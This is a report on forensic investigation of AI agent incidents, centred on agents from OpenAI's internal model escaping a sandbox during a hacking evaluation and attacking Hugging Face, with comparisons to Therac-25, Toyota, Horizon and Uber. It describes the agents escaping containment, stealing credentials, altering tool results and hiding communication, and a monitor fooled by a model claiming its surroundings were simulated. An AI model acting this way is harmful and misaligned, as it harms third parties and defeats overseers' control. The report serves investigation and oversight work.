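A commenter on LessWrong's page for the METR report objected that the investigators lacked the main model and seemed unable to run ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one factor at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. This is a fair criticism of their access. For example, one researcher suggested to METR that the agents might have treated messages from other agents as instructions, because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings. To test this, investigators would have needed the model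 so they could rerun the decision to join the attack with those messages removed, or with a clear note that nobody had authorised them. OpenAI had also put the question of training outside METR's remit.

Sol would have been a poor substitute for the internal model. OpenAI had trained the internal model to improve persistence and collaboration between agents, two of the most likely contributors to the incident. If Sol had refused, that would not show that the internal model would also have refused.

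OpenAI had good reasons to lock the model down. It had just discovered the attack and did not yet know how far the problem went. Encrypting the weights instead of deleting them also kept them available for later study. But the restriction lasted through all three of METR's visits, the last of which ended on 16 August. By then, a small, isolated experiment would have been worth the risk.

### Who should hold a dangerous checkpoint

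Air accident investigators control the wreckage partly because the airline and the manufacturer have a stake in the outcome. AI companies have a similar stake, which is a good argument for giving the checkpoint to someone else. But anyone with suitable hardware can run a stolen checkpoint. Every extra copy gives thieves another target, and a small investigating body may find it harder to protect a copy than the developer would.

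One solution is for the developer to store the encrypted checkpoint while an outside body holds its hash and one of the two keys needed to open it, so that neither could run the model alone. The developer would need the outside body's consent to delete the checkpoint, and a second encrypted copy at another site would protect against loss. Investigators would have control of the checkpoint, as they do with wreckage, without moving the weights to a less secure building.

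Supervised access would be enough for many experiments. METR already had a version of this on its three visits to OpenAI, which provided Sol without its usual cybersecurity filters and raised its usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. For a more dangerous model, investigators could start by rerunning single decisions on a machine with no network connection and no tools. The model's text might still include a working exploit or a stolen password, so someone would have to check anything taken out of the room. Longer reruns need a simulated internet and a sandbox. This model's agents had already escaped from one sandbox, so those experiments should wait for a much stronger one.

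Even under supervision, the developer controls the machine and can see which explanations the investigators are testing. An outside technician could at least verify the hash of the checkpoint as it loads and keep an independent record of every input and output.

The hold on the checkpoint should last until investigators have tested their explanation and other experts have had a chance to challenge it. The five years that LawAI proposes for incident evidence would be a sensible default. The model could be stolen for as long as it is kept, so the outside body should eventually be able to approve its deletion. Investigators should run the most important experiments early, because the original chips may go out of service long before the hold ends.

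Companies should also keep some checkpoints from training. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training and found that attempts to probe their surroundings without permission increased over part of one run that contributed to the internal model. With several checkpoints from that run, investigators could give each the same test to find out roughly when the behaviour appeared, then look at what the developers had been rewarding at that point.

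### Models on people's own computers

A developer can secure a model after an incident only if it controls every copy. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the evidence will be in whatever files the software leaves behind.

*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examined these files for three popular programs, Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp. Murtuza installed each on clean Windows 11 and Ubuntu Linux virtual machines, then analysed the disk and memory. The evidence included readable prompt histories, detailed logs of model use, and file signatures that examiners can search for on a seized computer.

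| Program | Where examiners should look first | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | The .ollama folder in the user's home directory, which holds models and logs by default | The user can install the program in another location |
| LM Studio | The .lmstudio folder, plus a configuration folder on Linux or a cache folder on Windows | On Linux, the program runs without a normal installation |
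| llama.cpp | The folder from which the user ran the program | There is no standard location |

These traces include several components that investigators need for a replay. An Ollama modelfile, for example, can set the temperature and the system prompt. Local models usually come as a single file in the GGUF format, which contains the weights and the information needed to turn text into tokens. Examiners should copy that file even if the original model is still available online, because the local version has usually been quantized. Quantization stores the weights less precisely to save space and can make the model less capable.

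Murtuza left out cloud systems and shared servers, and assumed that the suspect had not used techniques such as full disk encryption or file shredding. A careful criminal could use these techniques to leave much less evidence behind. An innocent user's prompt history may include medical or financial details unrelated to the case, so Murtuza argues that examiners must stay within the limits of their warrant.

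Agents are likely to be harder to investigate than the chat sessions and document summaries in Murtuza's scenarios. An agent's scaffold can send requests to Ollama through a local network port, and the only full record of the agent's tool calls may be in the scaffold's files, if it keeps any. The agent may also damage the computer that holds the evidence. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's machine and changed the system so much that the machine became unusable.

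At OpenAI, METR had about 1,300 transcripts but couldn't run the main model. Investigators may face almost the reverse problem when an open-weight agent attacks a company. If they can identify the model, they may be able to download the same weights and run them as often as they like, unless the user had retrained the model privately. But they may have no transcript, because the developer has no central log and the victim's servers record only the commands that arrived, not the prompt that led to them. Unless investigators find the computer that ran the agent, they may never learn whether its user ordered the attack.

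## Reconstructing the sequence of events

Evidence of an AI incident may sit on several organisations' computers, whose clocks may disagree. Before investigators can explain the incident, they have to work out what happened in what order, and sometimes the order alone rules out a cause. If an employee with a grudge logged in to an online shop's database two minutes after an AI agent had emptied it, that login doesn't explain the deletion.

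### One clock

An airliner's two recorders keep time separately, and the voice recorder's audio often has no time of day. Air traffic control's radio recordings and radar data are timestamped, but by other clocks. Crash investigators align these records by finding events that appear in more than one of them. Radio calls are especially useful because the flight data recorder logs when the pilot presses the transmit button, while the voice recorder and air traffic control both record the words.

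Here is how this might work for an invented flight:

| Event | Place in the record | Time on the tower's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Radio call on the voice recorder | 1:47:20 | 14:32:08 |
| Same call on the flight data recorder | Second 5,012 | 14:32:08 |
| Loud bang on the voice recorder | 1:47:50 | 14:32:38 |
| Engine power starts to fall on the flight data recorder | Second 5,044 | 14:32:40 |

The bang came two seconds before the power loss, so something may have broken and stopped the engine. A three-second error in the alignment could reverse that order, so investigators repeat the match with other radio calls. If the gap between two clocks changes from one call to the next, one is running faster than the other, and investigators correct for the difference. Radar timing is less precise because a rotating antenna detects the aircraft only once every several seconds, but investigators can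 shift the radar's altitude readings in time until the climbs and descents match those on the flight recorder.

Digital forensic examiners do much the same with computer logs. They convert every entry to one time zone, measure how far off each clock was, and merge the entries into a single list. In the shop's case, the scaffold sent the deletion command at 02:14:07.16 and received the reply at 02:14:09.87. Suppose the database server logged the command's arrival at 02:11:30.50 and its completion at 02:11:32.90. The uncorrected times would suggest that the server carried out the command before the scaffold sent it.

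The command can't have arrived before the scaffold sent it, so the server's clock was at least 156.66 seconds behind the scaffold's. The reply can't have reached the scaffold before the server finished, so the server's clock was at most 156.97 seconds behind. The examiner therefore knows the correction to within a third of a second. If the server logged the employee's login at 02:13:50, the login seems to come 17 seconds before the deletion command, but after correction it comes more than two minutes after the deletion.

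### Records with different keepers

Suppose 5% of the entries in each of two logs are wrong. If the errors are independent, both logs will be wrong about the same event only 0.25% of the time, and they will seldom be wrong in the same way. If the second log is a copy of the first, both will be wrong 5% of the time. Adding detail to one log, such as times to the millisecond, doesn't correct its false entries. Having different parties keep the logs also protects against tampering, because anyone who wants to falsify the record has to get into both systems.

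Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 shows how much investigators can learn from records that others kept for other purposes. The aircraft disappeared from controllers' screens about 40 minutes after take-off in March 2014, and investigators had neither of its flight recorders. Military radar had tracked it turning back across Malaysia. Logs at an Inmarsat satellite ground station showed that the aircraft's satellite terminal was still responding more than seven hours after take-off. Neither record had much detail, but investigators used the two together to redirect the search to a different ocean.

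### What Hugging Face recovered

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July 2026, it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend, but did not know which model was responsible (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

The company published a full technical timeline on 27 July. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The first took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July.

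Most of this came from a sandbox that belonged to neither company. A customer of the cloud provider Modal was running it, and the agents had taken it over as a base for the attack. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox. It mapped the actions in them to commands and correlated these with its own platform logs. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, and Hugging Face deciphered most of it using AI, in particular the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

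The two sets of logs complement each other. The agents controlled the base and could have changed the logs there, but Hugging Face kept the platform logs itself. The separation wasn't perfect, because the agents also gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines. The platform logs also helped the company conclude that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently related to hacking tests.

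noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions for each day:

| Date | Actions recovered |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

More than a quarter of these actions came before 11 July, when the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's own logs could have recorded little of that preparation. The actions peaked on 11 July, as did METR's count of messages on the agents' message board. This agreement is valuable because the board was on OpenAI's servers and the base was on Modal's.

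Other agreements between the published accounts are weaker evidence. Hugging Face's description of how the agents escaped from OpenAI's sandbox comes from OpenAI's blog. METR relied on both companies for some technical details, and OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work. Even if all three accounts describe the escape in the same way, a reader still has only OpenAI's evidence for it.

Hugging Face also lacked some important evidence. It referred to "the agent", while METR, which had the transcripts, counted about 700 agents. A victim's logs can be excellent evidence of what an attacker did but still leave investigators guessing at the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the aim was to steal test solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

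### The signals OpenAI missed

OpenAI's technical report extends the timeline back to May. The table combines the report with times from METR and Hugging Face and separates what happened from what people noticed. Artifactory is the server that supplied the agents with software packages, and ExploitGym is the hacking evaluation they were taking.

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
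|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving one another notes on Artifactory during training | No alert reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | No alert reported |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
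| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | A second alert led responders to the takeover, and they took the server offline |
| 7 July | Started new ExploitGym runs | OpenAI had approved the restart after blocking the known weaknesses |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | No alert reported |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | Posted working Hugging Face credentials on the main board | No alert reported |
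| 11 July, about 04:40 | Read files from a Hugging Face server | No alert reported at OpenAI |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers | No alert reported at OpenAI |
| 13 July | Lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face had locked them out |
| 17 July | | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own network | A third alert led responders to ExploitGym, but not yet to Hugging Face |
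| 20 July | | The two companies matched their evidence |

On 27 June, the day of the alert and two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, responders knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered.

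The July takeover was treated as a security fault, and the known weaknesses were fixed. The agents found another way out within about a day of the restart, which should not have happened if one faulty piece of software had been the only problem. The record from May onwards suggested that agents would keep looking for ways out, but nobody had put the episodes in chronological order.

A timeline can also make such warnings look more obvious than they were. To judge the 27 June decision fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts the staff handled that month and how many were harmless. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

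On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the agents to a break-in at Hugging Face by comparing records. OpenAI warned Hugging Face about the credentials it had found in the agents' outside account, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. That alone was not conclusive, since the agents had found some credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. But Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account in its own investigation. Three matches, including one with OpenAI's own server, were much harder to explain as coincidence.

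METR writes that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 that day. Both could be right if they were counting different things, but neither organization explains the difference. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. Investigators working together would probably have caught the discrepancy.

### Putting times on 1,300 transcripts

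METR had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, from which it identified over 70,000 messages and files. The board had 1.2 million entries, but about 87% of them were fragments of some 5,900 files that agents had split up to post.

The transcripts gave approximate times only for the start and end of each run. To estimate the rest, METR looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. It then spaced the steps between those moments evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 400 and 10:10 at step 440, METR would place step 410 at 10:02:30.

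This fails when one step takes much longer than the others. Suppose step 405 was a command that ran for eight minutes. The remaining 39 steps then share two minutes, and step 410 happened at about 10:08:28, six minutes later than the estimate.

METR tested the method by hiding known times and estimating each one from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. METR points out that these figures overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden time usually had another known time close by. Many of the steps METR needed to date had none nearby.

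METR therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of them, the agent had seen the time, and METR's figures were right to within a few seconds. The other ten times were estimates, and all were right to within a few minutes. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if 26% of all the estimates were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would include no bad ones 5% of the time.

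These times are good enough to show that the agents read Hugging Face's files before they ran code there, since those events were about 11 hours apart. They are less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first. At least three agents seem to have altered tool results before the agent whose method spread through the board did, but METR warns that its times may be wrong. The order matters when investigators want to know whether the agents learned a behaviour from one another or arrived at it separately.

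### Estimating what is missing

OpenAI initially selected about 285 transcripts for METR by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much of the activity they covered, METR took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with more messages and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

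OpenAI then supplied a larger set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first. It chose them with a simple search for ExploitGym runs that mentioned the board's address. Outsiders can understand and criticise a rule like that much more easily than a company's choice of what looks relevant. METR first learned from the larger set that agents had succeeded in altering tool results, which changed the findings.

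METR traced another 100 random messages to test the new set. It found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. For six more, it found the likely agent but not the action, mostly because the end of the transcript was missing or a container reset had erased part of it. It could not trace the last one. (METR's table lists seven messages in the middle group, possibly because one of them fits two of its categories.)

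A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. Suppose investigators trace 95 of 100 messages. The usual 95% range runs from the lowest true share that could reasonably produce a result this high to the highest that could reasonably produce one this low:

If the true share is 88.7%, the chance of tracing 95 or more is 2.5%.

If the true share is 98.4%, the chance of tracing 95 or fewer is 2.5%.

The true share is therefore probably between 89% and 98%. The same calculation for METR's results gives:

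| Result | Traced | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |
| METR found the exact action | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% |
| METR found at least the agent | 99 of 100 | 95% to just under 100% |

METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. This is slightly more confident than the sample alone supports, since the bottom of the range is 94.6%. METR's estimate that its dataset contained a bit over 90% of the activity fits the sample well. A separate calculation, based on the length of container resets, suggested that the resets had erased 3–4% of what these agents did after finding the board, which is also consistent.

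The method works because a message and the action that wrote it were stored on different systems, but it can only measure activity that reached the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting a message would not appear in the sample, and an agent that posted constantly would appear too often. Agents also passed information through other places, including Hugging Face's own datasets, though METR's scans suggest that this was a small minority of their communication.

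### AI agents as readers of evidence

If METR's transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, which is probably an underestimate, they would total nearly 2 billion words. One person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need about 65 years to read them. METR's investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR had Sol search every transcript twelve times, each time for a different behaviour. Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and scored their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then summarised the results, and people checked selected passages. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and METR did not have time to read much of the analysis from some searches.

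Some of the errors were basic. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Searches could also miss things nobody had thought to describe. For example, an early search for deception missed the altered tool results. METR found them through follow-up work and then ran a search specifically for tampering.

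A subtler problem was that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, which METR asked to review the case, made a similar mistake. It replied that the first might have overstated the concern, since the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

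The comparison is closer than METR would have liked, because some of the attackers had also run on Sol. Using another company's model, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, would have removed this particular conflict of interest, but that model would not necessarily have been better at reading the evidence.

Anthropic measured a similar effect when it tested whether one of its monitors would have caught the company's own incidents. The monitor, a Claude model that reads transcripts for dangerous behaviour, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

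However, removing the reasoning can also make harm harder to detect. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not noticed it and written about it. Investigators could have an AI read each transcript twice, with and without the chain of thought, and then start their own review with the passages where the two readings differ.

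An AI reader can also give a correct answer that the evidence doesn't support. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 64 cases from a simulated bank. In one case, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and cited "in-3" as its source. Two AI readers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, had to say which earlier records contained the account number and which of those the agent had cited.

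The researchers sometimes withheld the table showing which record each label referred to. Without it, a careful reader could see that the number appeared in the bill, but could not establish that "in-3" meant the bill. In 28 of the cases, the right answer to the question about the citation was therefore that the evidence was insufficient.

| Reader | Table supplied? | Unsupported answers, out of 28 | Of these, correct by luck or inference |
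|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | No | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 5 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet still found every place where the value appeared in all 64 cases, so it was not simply bad at reading logs. A test that checked only whether its answers were correct would have given it credit for the 22 guesses. A second reader would not have exposed all of them either, because the two readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes. Without the table, it declined to answer the citation question only in the 28 cases that needed the table.

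The study covers only 13 kinds of task in one simulated bank, and Yun and colleagues did not test human investigators, who also guess. But its remedy takes little effort. An AI reader should give the exact location of the record behind each finding, and ordinary software should check that the record exists and contains what the reader claims. People can then spend their time on findings that need judgment. METR's tracing exercise came close to this approach by requiring the specific action that wrote each message and counting a likely author separately.

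Checking the evidence an AI extracts does not show what it missed. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026) had AI extract evidence from phone data, and 40 of the 42 items it produced were correct. They also reported that it had found 100% of the relevant evidence, but they calculated this figure by assuming that it had missed nothing.

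### Searching for incidents nobody has reported

In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents. It had relied on an AI agent's search to decide which transcripts to review, and that search missed a batch. Staff found the batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It contained the January incident with an early version of Opus 4.6. Reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have uncovered this incident, because it was not among them.

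Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check. If a search catches a proportion s of all incidents, its chance of catching all four is s⁴. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still pass 5% of the time. The check is even weaker if the people who designed the search had the known incidents in mind, because a new incident might look different.

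Anthropic also could not settle the matter by reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first scan passed over. If ten of them contained serious incidents, the sample would have to include about 26% of the transcripts, or 122 million, to have a 95% chance of catching even one of the ten. Random samples are good for measuring common things, such as the share of messages METR could trace, but very poor for finding rare ones.

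Planted examples would be a better test. Somebody outside the search team could write 60 varied transcripts of fictional incidents and hide them among the transcripts being searched. If the search found all 60, its miss rate for incidents like those would probably be below 5%. The planted cases should include some in which the model insists that nothing is real, because Anthropic's monitor had trouble with those.

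Anthropic could also compare its results with network logs, which don't depend on what a model wrote or on how another model read it. If a firewall had recorded every outside address each run contacted, Anthropic could list the runs that made outside connections and see which ones the search had not flagged. Victims' logs would provide another check, but only if the victims looked at them. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the attacks.

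## How earlier software failures were investigated

Even with a good timeline, investigators still have to find out why something went wrong. A crash investigator can examine a cracked bolt under a microscope, but a faulty program usually looks the same after an accident as it did before. Since the 1980s, investigators have therefore looked for software faults by reproducing them, reading the source code, comparing the program's output with other records, and studying the data it logged.

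### The Therac-25 and the fast typist

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, several of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the best account.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, it hit the patient directly. Earlier models had hardware to prevent this, but its manufacturer, AECL, relied mainly on software in the Therac-25.

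After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch that indicated the turntable's position and redesigned that part of the machine. AECL claimed the redesign was at least 100,000 times safer, but the overdoses continued.

In March 1986, the operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she wanted electrons. She went back, changed it to "e" and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The display also indicated that the patient had received much too little radiation, so she pressed the key to continue, and the beam hit him again. Engineers from AECL, the manufacturer, tested the machine, could not reproduce the error, and suggested that he might have had an electric shock. The hospital put the machine back into use. Three weeks after the first accident, the same malfunction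 occurred with another patient. Both men died.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to repeat exactly what she had typed. After many attempts, they could produce Malfunction 54 at will by making the correction quickly. AECL's engineers had been typing too slowly and reproduced the fault only after Hager told them about the speed. They measured a dose of about 25,000 rads, whereas the first Tyler patient should have received 180.

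Once AECL knew what to look for, it could find the cause in the code. When the operator reached the end of the form, the software began setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. If she changed the treatment type and returned to the end of the form within that time, the part of the software that moved the turntable registered the change, but the part that set the beam did not. The turntable was then in position for electrons while the beam was set for X-rays. A log of the final prescriptions would have shown nothing wrong, because the operator had entered the right one.

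The same fault existed in an older model, the Therac-20. A physicist in Chicago had noticed that its fuses kept blowing when new students used it, and traced some of the failures to the unusual way they typed. The older machine's hardware kept a potentially lethal fault from doing more than blowing fuses. Near misses are worth investigating partly because they can reveal such faults.

Reproducing one fault did not rule out others. The January 1987 overdose in Yakima, Washington, came from a counter that could hold only 256 values. The software skipped a safety check whenever the counter wrapped around to zero, and the operator happened to press a button at one of those moments. The causes of some of the earlier overdoses remain uncertain. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, a later account, that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed and managed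 the software is incomplete.

Hager reproduced the fault without the source code, but he needed an intact machine, an operator who remembered what she had done, and the patience to keep trying after the manufacturer had failed. AECL's redesign after Hamilton shows the risk of not reproducing a fault. The company's explanation was plausible, but its engineers had never made the suspected switch cause an overdose.

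### Toyota and two reviews of the same software

In 2009 and 2010, many Toyota drivers complained that their cars had accelerated by themselves. Toyota recalled millions of vehicles because pedals could stick and floor mats could trap the accelerator. Some people also suspected the electronic throttle, since a computer opened it in response to signals from the pedal.

In March 2010, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, asked NASA to investigate Toyota cars. A NASA engineer told WardsAuto that the agencies had unrestricted access to Toyota's data and designs, including 280,000 lines of code. The agencies also exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation to see whether interference was disrupting the electronics. NASA's software specialists used programs to check the code for common errors. They also built simplified models of parts of the software and searched these for sequences of events that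 could open the throttle.

In the US Department of Transportation's February 2011 announcement, NASA's lead engineer said that NASA "found no evidence" that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations in Toyota vehicles. The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, went further and declared that there was no electronic cause. But NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* states that the failure to find proof did not vindicate the system, because no reasonable amount of testing could show that such complex software was free of errors.

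Lawyers suing Toyota later hired Michael Barr, a specialist in the software that runs inside machines. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013), he says he led seven engineers who began reviewing the source code in January 2012. NASA had delivered its findings within a year, while Barr's team had about 21 months before he testified in October 2013 at an Oklahoma trial over a 2007 crash that injured a Toyota Camry's driver and killed her passenger.

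Barr testified that several defects could corrupt the computer's memory and stop a task he called Task X. This task controlled the throttle angle and ran some of the safety checks, so its failure could leave the throttle open and disable those checks at the same time. Engineers on his side tested this by fault injection, which means causing a failure on purpose. When they stopped the task in a real car, the driver lost control of the throttle. If the driver was already braking when the task stopped, the car could keep accelerating until the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a speeding car.

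Some of the difference came from access. Barr said that NASA had wrongly believed the 2005 Camry's main memory could detect and correct errors. An investigator who believes this has much less reason to ask what happens when a bit of memory changes. Even investigators with unrestricted access to documents can be misled by errors in them, and NASA would have needed to check the document describing the memory against the chip itself.

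The two teams also had to answer different questions. According to the National Academies' *Review of NHTSA Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, NHTSA wanted to know whether an unknown electronic defect might warrant a formal investigation. NASA looked for a defect that could explain the complaints. The Oklahoma jury had to decide whether a defect had probably caused one crash, and it could base its verdict on weaknesses in the design combined with evidence from the road. Koopman (2014), who also testified against Toyota as a software expert, mentions 150 feet of skid marks that suggested the driver had braked against an open throttle.

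The jury found Toyota liable, and the company settled before the jurors decided on punitive damages. But nobody had a record of Task X failing in that car. Fault injection had only shown what would happen if the task stopped. The skid marks were evidence of braking, and perhaps of an open throttle, but not of what had opened the throttle.

Outsiders have had trouble judging either side. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the agencies had reached their conclusions. Barr's testimony and redacted slides are public, but his full expert report is not. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) lists some of the problems that he and Koopman described, including thousands of global variables, which are values that many parts of a program can change. Global variables make software hard to review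 because an error in one place can show up somewhere apparently unrelated.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The UK Post Office's Horizon system, supplied by Fujitsu, kept the accounts of local branches from 1999. If Horizon showed more money than a branch had in its till, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. According to the Law Society Gazette, courts used evidence from Horizon to convict more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

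Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. The Post Office was among those that wanted this rule changed. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Courts then presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless somebody produced evidence that it hadn't.

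The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held most of the evidence needed to challenge Horizon. A subpostmaster could see the shortfall on the screen but not the software, Fujitsu's fault reports or other branches' accounts. The legal presumption that computers are reliable may have had less direct influence than people often assume. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case involving a subpostmaster. Courts can treat a computer as reliable without citing the presumption.

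A group of 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, made the breakthrough by suing the Post Office. Their expert used Fujitsu's internal records, including a log of known errors that the Post Office had resisted disclosing, to match the faults to their effects on branch accounts. At Dalmellington in Scotland, for example, a screen froze while staff were recording an £8,000 delivery of cash. They pressed Enter several times, the system recorded the delivery four times, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs had caused such shortfalls.

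This still did not settle whether a bug had caused each person's shortfall. Much of the evidence was old or missing, and reviewing every conviction separately would have taken years. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the convictions together, and ministers accepted that this might clear some people who were guilty. Subpostmasters convicted over Capture, an earlier system that ran from floppy disks, were still contesting their convictions in 2026. The Post Office opposed the first of their appeals, as Lord Beamish complained in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

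The legal presumption has proved harder to remove than the convictions. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025) asked for views on changing it. In February 2026 the justice minister Baroness Levitt told the House of Lords that the presumption could be an "enormous obstacle for defendants". But she feared that a broad return to section 69 could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because text messages, emails and medical records all come from computers (Parallel Parliament, *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*).

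The following month, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a narrower version. It would have removed the presumption and let courts accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after the government promised to deal with the problem through court rules, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Arbuthnot noted in the same debate that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that stricter rules there and elsewhere had not stopped the courts from working.

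In May, officials brought draft rules to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee. The minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), record the committee's worry about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer had worked. The committee approved the draft for consultation with the peers who had taken part in the debate. According to its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026), the proposal would encourage lawyers to comply with existing conditions for hearsay evidence but would not abolish the presumption. The committee's next changes, in *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not alter the hearsay rules, so the presumption remained in force after both the bill and that round of new rules.

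Chakrabarti's version seems a sensible compromise. It would spare courts arguments over every text message, but a defendant with a real objection could still make the prosecution show that the system was reliable. It leaves open Baroness Kidron's question of how someone can challenge a system without access to it. Someone blamed by an AI company for an agent's actions could face the same difficulty if the company holds the transcript, the scaffold and the model.

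### Uber's car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was behind the wheel. NTSB investigators could use the car's logs to see what its sensors had detected and how its software had interpreted it. The table below summarizes the sequence of events in the NTSB's 2019 report.

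| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction yet |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, though she was partly in the car's path |
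| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system detected the pedestrian in plenty of time to stop. But each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object even though she had been walking steadily across the road. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

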